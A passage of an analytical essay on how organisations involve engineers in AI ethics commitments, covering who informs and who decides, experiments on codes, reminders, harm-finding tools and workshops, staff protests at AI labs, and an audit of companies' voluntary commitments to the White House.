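2. Technical staff hold those facts, and the people who write the promises usually do not.
3. Facts that arrive after the promise come too late.
4. So the organisation should involve technical staff before it promises anything.

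Premise 1 is hard to dispute, although other facts matter too, such as the budget and what applicants can understand.

Premise 2 is true less often than it seems. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Several said that records of their companies' models were incomplete, or that nobody understood a whole model because its developers had left. A company that rents a model from a supplier may know even less. Technical staff are still the people most likely to realise what the organisation doesn't know. Facebook's privacy engineers could not say where all the data went, which was a good reason not to promise anything about its use.

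Late advice is common. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, so corrections were rushed before launch, if they were possible at all. Late advice can still be useful if the organisation can correct its promise before anyone relies on it. Early advice can't cover facts that don't exist yet. Amsterdam learned from a pilot that the bias in its welfare software had reversed, which no early conversation with engineers could have revealed. Early advice is an estimate, so technical staff need to be able to revise it after each test.

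With those limits, the argument supports asking technical staff for facts and consulting them before publishing a promise. It also supports the veto, because an organisation misleads people if it publishes a promise that its engineers believe is unworkable. It does not support letting engineers decide on values.

### When "impossible" means "inconvenient"

An engineer who dislikes a commitment can get rid of it by calling it impossible, and few managers could tell whether that was true. Some of the product teams that Ali and colleagues heard about assumed that any change to improve fairness would "degrade" their models, though they could have tested this. One interviewee, who worked in trust and safety, often encountered this fear but had not found that such changes made models worse in practice. That is one person's experience, and fairness and performance do sometimes conflict, as the mathematics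 of fairness shows.

Engineers can also make honest mistakes, or be right only for a while, as with the cost of Anthropic's misuse filters, so their veto should never be permanent.

The best protection is a rule that engineers who call a commitment infeasible must give evidence. They state the kind of obstacle, such as a proof of impossibility or a cost, what the team tried and when, and what would change the answer. Without this evidence, their objection no longer blocks the commitment. Anyone who doubts the finding can ask for a second opinion from an engineer who reports to a different manager and would not have to do the extra work. Colleagues may share the same assumptions, so for a high-stakes commitment the second engineer should come from outside the organisation.

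The same rule should apply to the word "feasible", since a team close to a launch has reasons to say yes. In Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews, some product teams made their own ethics fixes without consulting ethics staff because they believed they knew their systems best. Some of these fixes missed the cause of the problem, and ethics staff had to redo them. In one company, staff added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

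### Moral questions in technical language

Technical staff may also settle a moral question without noticing that it is one. Ali and colleagues report that when ethics staff offered engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across groups of people, some engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often no law or agreed standard set the number. The engineers were in effect asking how unequally the company may treat people, and anyone who answered "80%" to keep the project moving would have settled that question without giving a reason.

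Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues more broadly that practices that rely on numbers, such as model cards (standard summaries of a model's uses and test results), gain authority at the expense of people who know a harm from experience. Widder recommends that people doing technical work state clearly what it cannot show, as they do when they list the known omissions in a written requirement.

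Companies can also focus so much on how to build a system that they neglect whether to build it. According to Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), companies often apply their ethical principles while engineers are building a system, long after someone senior has agreed to supply it to a particular client. A face-recognition system could be equally accurate for every group and still help that client track protesters.

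A team can reduce this problem by answering two questions separately and in writing. Technical staff answer "What error rates can we reach, and what would that require?" Someone else answers "Which of these is acceptable, and to whom?" Engineers should be free to comment on the second question too, because they sometimes see a moral problem before anyone else does. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) followed a technical team in a large European city's administration. The team built a model that measured the usable width of pavements, to help people in wheelchairs. The engineers realised that the same model could find badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots, which would let the city fine their owners without making any street more accessible. If the city had asked them only whether the model worked, it might not have heard about this.

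### Whose priorities?

Even a conscientious engineer may have different priorities from the people a system affects. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed people who failed attention checks, 516, 607 and 140 remained. Participants chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. They also rated values in particular situations, such as a bank predicting who will repay a loan, and said which of two conflicting values should take priority.

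In the census-matched group, 76% put safety in their top five, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most values less important than the public did.

These differences were modest. After adjustment for age, politics and other characteristics, practitioners rated privacy, accountability and transparency 0.08 to 0.10 lower, against a baseline of about 0.8. The groups mostly agreed on how to resolve conflicts between values. All three preferred privacy to performance, and safety to autonomy. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. After adjustment, practitioners did not differ from the public by a statistically significant amount on any of the five conflicts,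 though a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 140 practitioners.

Technical training does not seem to be the cause, since familiarity with machine learning did not predict different priorities. Politics explained more. Among the practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this political gap accounted for about 27% of the difference over fairness. The practitioners may also be unusual, because 156 of the 175 answered an open call on Twitter. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) points out that the survey did not record why people preferred one value to another.

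The survey is a reason not to let practitioners settle questions of value alone, but not a reason to exclude them. The same objection applies to executives, who are not representative of the public either. An organisation that wants to know what the public thinks can survey crowdworkers, whose priorities were close to the public's. Paying all 755 of them $2.80 each cost about $2,100. Jakesch and colleagues warn that such answers cannot establish what an organisation ought to do. The general public's priorities may also differ from those of the people a particular system affects, such as welfare applicants.

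Job titles are a poor guide to who has thought about these questions, so an organisation should choose whom to consult by what they know. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports a survey of 414 AI development workers in 43 countries. Managers and requirements analysts did more than others to build ethics guidelines into the work, but familiarity with ethical principles varied more within each role than between roles.

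### Responsibility without power

Involvement can also make people feel or look responsible for things they can't control. In the city team that Rattay and colleagues followed, a data scientist they call Nadine became the "Ethics Owner" after a training workshop. She turned concerns raised in discussion into tasks on the team's list, because the team would not otherwise have acted on them. She took the job seriously but disliked the title, saying "It feels heavy."

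Rattay and colleagues call this strain moral stress, the anxiety of people who doubt that they can meet their moral obligations. Nadine's teammates shared the burden, but the rest of the organisation offered little help. Other departments asked the team what AI could do for them. The team saw ethical problems in some of the requests but had no mandate to change them. Its project manager expected that a manager would eventually have to sign off on "a sort of political choice". This happened despite the city's public manifesto, in-house ethics experts and five years of work.

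In a company, raising a problem can put a person's career at risk. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left, because anyone in that job who found a serious problem just before a launch would in effect have to become a whistle-blower, with no protection.

Organisations should solve this by matching responsibility to power. Keeping engineers out of ethical questions would not work, since Nadine's team would still have noticed the problem with the pavement model. The person who can change the project should sign the decision, and the record should include what technical staff advised, so that nobody can later blame them for a choice they opposed. Whoever receives a warning must answer it by a set date. The owner of a requirement also needs the authority to suspend the system, because without it they would be blamed for problems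 they could not stop.

### What authority staff have in practice

Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed were ethics staff at large companies, and they had little power to require anything. They had to persuade one product team after another to work with them. One of them rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered instead to help teams make a better product. A director at one large company had never felt the need to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. An intern looked for evidence that a company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but never saw any strong enough. He also had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to find out what earlier staff had tried.

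By 2023, when Ahlawat and colleagues did their interviews, some companies had formal reviews in which specific people had to approve each stage of a release. These reviews helped, but less than one might expect. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined procedures recalled that, for one major launch, the ethics team was given three months and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In general, ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring them didn't delay anyone's product.

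At least nine of the 26 thought that their main job was to provide good information, and that they lacked the background to make the final decision. The scientist with the three-month deadline was frustrated by the compromises that followed, but still thought product managers should decide. This division of labour is defensible if the person deciding has to respond to the information, but apparently nobody had to in that launch.

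Lawyers had more power. According to one participant, a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. So companies can make a veto work when they take the consequences seriously. But the lawyers' power also narrowed what ethics staff could do, since some teams moved to legal compliance and had less time for explaining models or giving users more control. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work done if it made the product perform worse and no legal risk was involved.

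Engineers outside ethics teams face similar limits. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had encountered at work, and interviewed 21 of them. Small problems were the easiest to resolve. When an engineer reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated and found a mistake in the data. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, objected to the business itself but saw no point in saying so, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

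Engineers also differ in how much they risk by raising a concern. Widder and colleagues found that money worries, immigration status and workplace culture all limited people's power to get a concern resolved. An engineer who would have to leave the country after losing a job risks much more than a colleague with savings and citizenship. Ali and colleagues heard that people from marginalised groups often felt the strongest duty to speak up and also faced the greatest pressure when they did.

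An engineer's willingness to build something is weak evidence that it is acceptable. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. Nearly three-quarters said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. Yet more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Some of those willing to build such a tool may have thought it justified, and others may have been afraid to refuse.

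Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, summarise the problem as "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They interviewed engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities, and built their explanation from what the engineers told them, a method known as grounded theory. They identify five obstacles:

- Engineers work far from the people who use the system.
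- Checklists and software tools take the place of ethical thought.
- Leaders reward speed.
- Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over time.
- Companies ask engineers for ethical judgements that they have no training to make.

They conclude that more ethics training will not fix the problem. The last obstacle is a lack of training, which fits awkwardly with that conclusion. They propose adding people from other disciplines to the team, which would help if those people had some authority. Otherwise the company would have more people who know about the problem but cannot act on it.

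### What interviews cannot establish

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ahlawat and colleagues adopted the theory that Ali and colleagues had used, in which ethics staff are entrepreneurs trying to change an institution from within. The two groups were therefore likely to notice similar things.

None of the interview studies can show how common the problems are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who declined may have had worse problems to report, or none. Widder and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had ethical concerns, so they make no claim about engineers in general.

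Interviewees may also be wrong about why their advice failed. About a dozen of the 26 people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. The study did not seek out lawyers, so its account of their power comes from other people. Rattay and colleagues avoided some of these problems by watching a team for five weeks and attending 30 of its meetings, but they describe only that team.

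Interviews cannot show that products would be better if ethics or technical staff had more authority. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar projects that gave these staff different amounts of authority, and check what happened to each staff recommendation and to the people the products affected.

### When internal routes fail

People in the industry told IT Brew that an engineer who objects to a project can talk to a manager privately, gather colleagues who share the concern, or ask to move to other work. Moving protects the engineer's conscience, but the company can give the same task to someone else. If none of this changes the project, staff can go public together or leave.

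In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later rose to 1,171. They asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down immediately (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

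The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, who have as much internal authority as almost anyone. Coordination had failed between companies rather than within them. According to the letter, each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This is the claim that "competitors would gain", and in this case outside coordination could change what is feasible.

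Signing alongside the chief executive carries little risk, so the letter is poor evidence of whether staff can object when their leaders disagree. Endorsing it was also easy, because the request was addressed to the government and bound no company. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Resigning requires a greater personal sacrifice. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported in September 2026 that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that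 it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

People who give up such jobs probably believe what they say, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are right, because most of the evidence stays inside the company. OpenAI's reply is just as hard to check. A more useful reply would state what the person warned about, who reviewed the warning, and what the reviewer decided.

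Deciding whether to stay is difficult. *AI ethicists dirty hands problem* (2022) explains that ethicists who work outside the industry avoid complicity in systems they think are wrong, but people with the power to change those systems may not listen to them. When an engineer who writes the safety reports leaves, the company also loses someone who knew the facts, and its next promise may rest on worse information.

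### Who informs, who decides and who can appeal

In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali recommends giving ethics staff formal authority to require changes and starting reviews while a product is still an idea. Some companies already ask product teams for an early impact assessment. If the product has a sensitive use, such as bail decisions, and might treat some groups unfairly, ethics staff join the project until it is finished. Ali warns that product teams may simply tick the boxes that suit them.

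The table below gives one way to divide the decisions. An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision, and that person should reply in writing before the release. People must be able to appeal without losing their jobs. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) suggests that regulation could help protect ethics staff, and engineers who raise concerns need the same protection.

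| Decision | Who informs | Who decides | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the commitment means and whom it serves | Ethics staff, technical staff, people affected | Leadership, or elected officials in a public body | People affected, any member of staff |
| Whether the law allows it | Technical staff, on what the system does | Legal staff | Leadership, by asking an outside lawyer |
| Whether it is feasible, by what means and when | Engineers who know the system | A senior engineer outside the project, on written evidence | Anyone, by asking for a second opinion |
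| How much to spend on it | Technical staff, finance staff | Leadership | The owner of the commitment |
| How many errors to accept, and who bears them | Technical staff on what is achievable, people affected on the harm | The owner, with advice from ethics staff | People affected, technical staff |
| How to build it within those limits | Ethics staff | Technical staff | Ethics staff, if the design changes whom it might harm |
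| Whether to release it | Testers, technical staff, ethics staff | A named executive, who cannot waive a stopping rule | Technical staff, ethics staff |
| Whether to stop it in an emergency | Anyone who sees a problem | Whoever is on duty | Product managers, after the system has stopped |
| Whether to work on a project one objects to | The manager, who explains the intended use | The employee | The employee, if the organisation punishes a refusal |

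In a start-up, one engineer may hold several of these roles. That engineer should still write "we can reach 98%" and "98% is good enough" as separate statements, so that a colleague who knows nothing about the software can challenge the second.

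## Which ways of involving engineers have been shown to work

An organisation can give its engineers a proper say and still find that they overlook problems, or see them and build the same product anyway. Companies try to prevent this with codes of ethics, reminders, workshops, checklists and software tools. Such a method can work at three levels, which the housing agency's refusal letters illustrate:

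- **Noticing:** engineers find more problems. They realise that the log stops at the first rule an applicant failed.
- **Choosing:** engineers make a different decision. They repair the log instead of polishing the letters.
- **System behaviour:** the software treats people differently. Applicants who failed two rules get letters that give both.

Applicants benefit only if the system's behaviour changes. The interview studies found that engineers who notice more may still lack the time or authority to act. The system can also improve without anyone noticing more, for instance when somebody supplies better data. Deng and colleagues found few controlled experiments, so conclusions about what works depend on a handful of studies.

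### Reading a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, changes decisions. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. They imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, while the others read that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

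The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) and 21 of the 56 who had not (38%) were willing to write software that evaded a test.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the five-point difference is about 19 points either way, so the study could easily have missed the effect of a code that changed the minds of one professional in ten. The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what a code adds to such a statement. Each question set out the dilemma, so the study could not test whether a code helps people notice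 one, and it measured only what participants said they would do. McNamara and colleagues also cite studies in other fields, several of which found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

A news story may influence decisions more than a code of ethics does. Afterwards, 19 of the 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of those 19 had been willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove the story changed their answers, but adding a real case to each rule would take very little effort.

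### Better data, reminders and written guidance

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested software written by about 400 machine learning engineers. Each engineer built a program to predict adults' mathematics scores from biographical details on a job application. The programs made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. Some applications were identical except for the person's gender, so the researchers could see whether a program treated men and women differently.

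About 80% of the engineers were attending a university machine learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers. A computer randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions.

| Training data | Help given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Unrepresentative | None | The comparison group |
| Unrepresentative | A reminder that the data might be biased | More accurate, mainly through lower variance |
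| Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short guide to correcting the data | Less bias among those who understood the guide, but worse programs overall than with the reminder alone |

Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of this benefit came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with better data worked longer and responded more strongly to rewards. The short workshop paper gives no other effect sizes, leaving them to a longer manuscript.

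To see why the reminder helped so little with bias, it is useful to split a program's error in two:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and variance is how widely predictions scatter. Suppose a woman's real score is 260, and three engineers' programs predict 230, 240 and 250. After a reminder, they predict 238, 240 and 242. The average squared error falls from 467 to 403, but the average prediction is still 20 points too low. A company that had promised to treat women fairly would still be breaking that promise, even though its software had become more accurate.

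Most engineers who received the guide did not follow it. In the trial's public registration, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had suggested that programmers might ignore new techniques, apply them wrongly or not understand them. The success of those who did understand the guide is hard to interpret, because the trial did not assign engineers to understand it, and those who did may have been better engineers to begin with.

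#### How far homework resembles a product

The task was realistic in some ways. Engineers wrote working software, and nearly a third of the bootcamp participants had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. But the engineers had no manager, launch date or customers, and they could not question whether anyone should predict these scores.

The largest difference is in the rewards. The researchers graded each program on a representative population, so an engineer who reduced bias could expect a better mark. A company may instead reward engineers for meeting a deadline or increasing sales. The findings therefore apply best to teams whose success depends on tests that cover everyone the system will affect.

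The engineers were also given representative data, which an organisation has to collect. Amsterdam trained its welfare model on data about people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. To get a representative sample, the city would have had to investigate applicants at random, which would have been a moral problem in itself because many of them had given no cause for suspicion.

### Warnings at the moment of choice

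A reminder may work better if it appears while an engineer is making the relevant decision. In *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows*, 34 participants had 10 minutes to build a model from American mortgage data with a simplified tool. One group saw a notice whenever they selected an attribute such as race or gender, and also saw charts explaining the finished model. The other group saw only performance figures.

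The group with notices used significantly fewer sensitive attributes. Their models also had substantially smaller gaps between demographic groups in how often they approved applicants who, according to the data, deserved approval. However, the experiment was very small and brief, and because the notices and charts came together, it is unclear which helped. Participants did not find the tool significantly harder to use, which matters for a warning that people will see every day.

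*JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that warns data scientists, while they write code, about missing data and columns that can stand in for race or gender.

The wording of a warning can also matter. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* reports an experiment in which business decision-makers read arguments about AI fairness. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon AI for human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared AI with the existing process had the opposite effect. A useful warning should therefore describe the problem, a possible remedy and how well people do the same job now.

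### Spotting harms while prototyping

Farsight is a tool for people who build AI applications by writing instructions for a language model. Based on those instructions, it shows news reports about related failures and suggests how the application might be used, whom it might affect and what harm it might cause. If the application detects abusive text, for example, Farsight might suggest that an employer could use it to screen job applicants.

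Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the Farsight tool on 42 people at Google. Each participant first spent up to 10 minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser. They then had up to 25 minutes to examine another application using either Farsight, the simpler Farsight Lite, or a document based on existing guides to harm. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser without help.

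| Aid (14 people each) | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Document | −0.14 |

All three groups had the same practice, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the gains. At first, most participants started by looking at technical faults, such as a wrong summary, but afterwards more of them started by considering who would use the product and in what situation.

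Longer lists are useful only if the extra harms are worth considering. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which aid the participant had used. The average scores did not change significantly, but the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 on likelihood and 0.09 on severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings this inconsistent could have hidden a fall in quality.

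The experiment tested whether participants noticed problems, and only minutes after they had used the tool. Farsight does not help people fix those problems, although some participants suggested remedies unprompted, such as letting people appeal when software removes their posts. The time needed is modest, at 25 minutes per person, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in total for a team of eight.

### Google's moral imagination workshops

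Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, describe workshops intended to change the habits of whole teams. They argue that training individuals is not enough, because an engineer who raises a concern still has to persuade the team. Colleagues may even share the concern privately while everyone continues as before. Google ran more than 50 of these workshops in two years, usually for teams in the early stages of a project. Each has four steps:

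1. **Reflection.** The team states the values behind its work and looks for places where its plans fall short of them.
2. **Expansion.** Facilitators present a story, written for that team, about its technology 5 or 10 years in the future. Participants play roles in small groups and argue against each other. They also list possible harms and consider whose views they are missing.
3. **Evaluation.** The team learns several approaches to moral reasoning and uses them to work through a conflict between values in its own project.
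4. **Action.** The team writes "responsibility objectives", which can go into its official goals or the product's requirements.

Lange and colleagues, who worked at Google, say that their paper does not test whether the workshops are effective. In their experience, participants become better at anticipating ethical risks. The 50 workshops show that a large company can run the programme, but not that its products changed. The paper does not say how long a workshop lasts. If one took half a day, 12 participants would spend a total of 48 hours, and the facilitators would need extra time to write the story.

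The responsibility objectives would make a test fairly easy. Google could choose at random which teams attend first, then compare their products six months later with those of teams that have not yet attended.

*Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which a workshop about cognitive biases significantly reduced optimism bias and anchoring (the tendency to stick to a first idea or figure) when people discussed software design. Practitioners improved more than students. The experiment did not concern ethics, but a team that is less optimistic about its design should also be less likely to promise too much.

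### Checklists and ethical user stories

According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Michael Madaio and others at Microsoft Research designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies. They asked the practitioners how they currently handled fairness, what they wanted from a checklist and how their companies might use one. Their answers are good evidence of what practitioners want, but they do not show that teams with the checklist build fairer products. A later paper by Madaio and others, cited in *PASTA* (2026), is about "articulation work", the coordination needed to customise such checklists for a particular team.

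A team using a checklist typically answers the questions together and records who will deal with each open item. If six people spent four minutes on each of 30 questions, the meeting would take 12 hours of staff time. Written guidance failed in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, and a checklist could fail too, since people can also misunderstand or ignore it. Recording the answers at least lets a manager see which questions the team skipped.

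Ethical user stories need less time. Many software teams describe planned work in "user stories", which state who wants something and why. An ethical user story does the same for someone the system could harm. The housing agency might write: "As an applicant who failed two rules, I want the letter to list both, so that I don't reapply and fail again." The team then adds a test, such as the 98% threshold for complete letters, and puts the story on its usual task list.

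A story takes a few minutes to write, though the work it describes could take weeks. The closest evidence is the task list that Nadine, the "Ethics Owner", kept for her city team. It suggests a way to get from noticing an issue to choosing what to do about it, but there was no similar team without an Ethics Owner for comparison.

### Mixed teams

In *What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation*, Brusseau (2020) describes how philosophers, AI engineers and doctors evaluated a device that looks for signs of heart disease in electrocardiograms. Online meetings of 8 to 12 people worked well. The doctors described problems they expected in practice, while the philosophers started from a list of principles and asked how each applied to the device.

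Trying the device was especially useful. It showed patients only a red or a green result, and seeing the colours made the team ask what a patient would conclude from them, whether people with a green result would stop looking after their health, and how much risk red meant. The company added a yellow result, but Brusseau does not say whether the evaluation caused this, and he doubts that adding yellow solved the problem.

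Mixed teams can also waste a lot of time. One call turned into an argument about capital punishment after Brusseau used an example from Kant, and a fruitless hour with 10 people takes 10 hours of work. The team also changed its list of principles more than once and redid its analysis each time. It finally reached agreement when each member filled in a short form that matched every concern to a principle and a conflict between values. Brusseau thinks the main benefit of such an evaluation is that the company faces difficult questions, which affects what it notices.

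Cowgill and colleagues offer a different reason for mixing teams. They found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased programs, although only about 5% of their engineers were Black or Latino. But two men's programs tended to make similar errors, while a man's and a woman's errors overlapped less. If two programs have equal error variance *s*² and a correlation of *r* between their errors, the variance after averaging their predictions is:

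s² × (1 + r) ÷ 2

Averaging cuts the variance by 10% when the correlation is 0.8 and by 30% when it is 0.4. An organisation could get this benefit by having two engineers build models separately, which would roughly double the hours spent on modelling. Like the reminder, this makes predictions more accurate but not necessarily less biased.

### The evidence at each level

| Method | Level measured | Result |
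|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics (McNamara and colleagues) | Choosing, as intentions | No detectable effect |
| Better data (Cowgill and colleagues) | System behaviour | Less bias |
| General reminder (same experiment) | System behaviour | More accurate, with little change in bias |
| Written guidance (same experiment) | System behaviour | Most engineers did not follow it |
| Notices and charts in a modelling tool | Choosing and system behaviour | Fewer sensitive attributes, smaller gaps |
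| Farsight (Wang and colleagues) | Noticing | Two to three more harms found |
| Workshop on cognitive biases | Choosing, as arguments about a design | Less optimism bias and anchoring |
| Moral imagination workshops | None | Organisers report greater awareness |
| Fairness checklist | None | Practitioners helped to design it |
| Ethical user stories | None | One observed team did something similar |
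| Mixed team (Brusseau) | None | One participant reports useful questions |

### Can training work if the incentives are wrong?

Critics of ethics training argue that it cannot change what a company rewards. Several practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said that companies often hold ethics reviews too late to have much influence on the choice of data. If better data does the most to reduce bias, companies that hold late reviews miss their best chance to reduce it.

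The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues supports part of this objection, since rewards did affect how hard engineers worked. But rewards had more effect on engineers with better data, because each extra hour they worked achieved more. Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, a report on a talk by Cowgill, calls data, effort and incentives complements. Suppose a bonus leads engineers with poor data to work one more hour, which barely changes bias, while engineers with good data work four more hours and halve it. A company that tried the bonus with poor data would wrongly conclude that incentives don't matter.

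The experiment does not test the critics' main point, because its rewards never conflicted with fairness. If a company pays engineers according to how long people stay on its app, better data and larger bonuses will probably make them better at keeping people there, whatever the company has promised about users' control. The company has to change what it rewards before engineers' extra effort can help it keep the promise.

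The guidance in the experiment was one short document, without practice or anyone to ask for help. Better teaching might have done more, so the result doesn't show that training is useless. Better data also solves the problem for only one project if the same people collect the next dataset carelessly. Dong, Patil and colleagues (2024) make a similar point when they compare fixing algorithms alone to modifying cigarettes instead of helping smokers quit.

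### The combination with the best support

For commitments about fair predictions, the evidence favours spending first on data and on what the organisation rewards, then adding cheap prompts at the moments when engineers make decisions:

1. **Data.** Before modelling starts, someone checks whom the training data leaves out, and leadership pays to fill the gaps where it can do so without harming people. This step has the strongest experimental support.
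2. **Rewards.** The team tests its system on a representative sample and reports results for each group. Its success depends on those results as well as on the launch date. The support for this is indirect, because the experiment varied the size of the rewards but not their purpose.
3. **Prompts.** The modelling tool warns engineers when they select a risky input, and suggests what to do instead. One small experiment supports this.
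4. **Harms.** During prototyping, each member of the team spends 25 minutes looking for harms with a tool such as Farsight. The team then turns the most serious ones into user stories, each with a test and an owner. Only the first half of this step has experimental support.
5. **Help.** An engineer who has already corrected biased data works alongside the team. Nobody has compared this with written guidance, but most engineers did not follow the guidance.

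For a team of eight, the fourth step would take about 11 hours, including a one-hour meeting to choose the harms. The work on data will usually take far more time, and for some commitments it is the wrong place to start. For example, keeping a promise to delete users' messages depends more on engineers noticing early that nobody records which messages go into which model.

No experiment has tested the whole combination. An organisation with 20 teams could give the full set of measures to 10 teams, chosen at random, and to the other 10 six months later. During those six months, it could compare how often each team's system met its requirements and record how many hours the measures took. With only 20 teams, the trial would detect only a large effect, but it would still be more informative than a survey of how much people enjoyed the training.

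## When a public commitment cannot be kept

Even an organisation that involves its engineers well will sometimes find that it has published a promise it cannot keep. Its response matters a great deal to the people who relied on the promise. Suppose the housing agency has announced that every refusal letter will give every reason from January, and then learns that its log stops at the first rule an applicant fails.

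| Response | What the agency does | What applicants get |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping | Repairs the log in time | Complete letters from January |
| Narrowing | Limits the promise to families with children | Complete letters for some, the old letters for the rest |
| Postponing | Moves the start to July | Complete letters six months late |
| Replacing | Offers a phone call with an officer who has read the file | The reasons, if they are able to call |
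| Quietly dropping | Deletes the promise from its website | The old letters, and no warning |

The agency could also drop the promise openly. Applicants would get the same letters as if it had dropped it quietly, but they would know to ask for their files before appealing. One revision can combine several of these responses, and an agency that keeps postponing has in effect dropped the promise. Organisations tend to call all of them "updates" or "clarifications", so readers have to compare the old and new wording to work out who now gets less.

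### The promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to check from outside the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

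The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria (83%), Anthropic 24 (80%) and Apple four (13%). The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right. With 11 companies at zero and none at full marks, the average could not exceed 21%.)

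These scores measure what companies disclosed, not necessarily what they did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail may help thieves. Some of the high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models met the criteria automatically. The scores also do not measure whether the commitments changed anything, since some companies might have done the same work without them.

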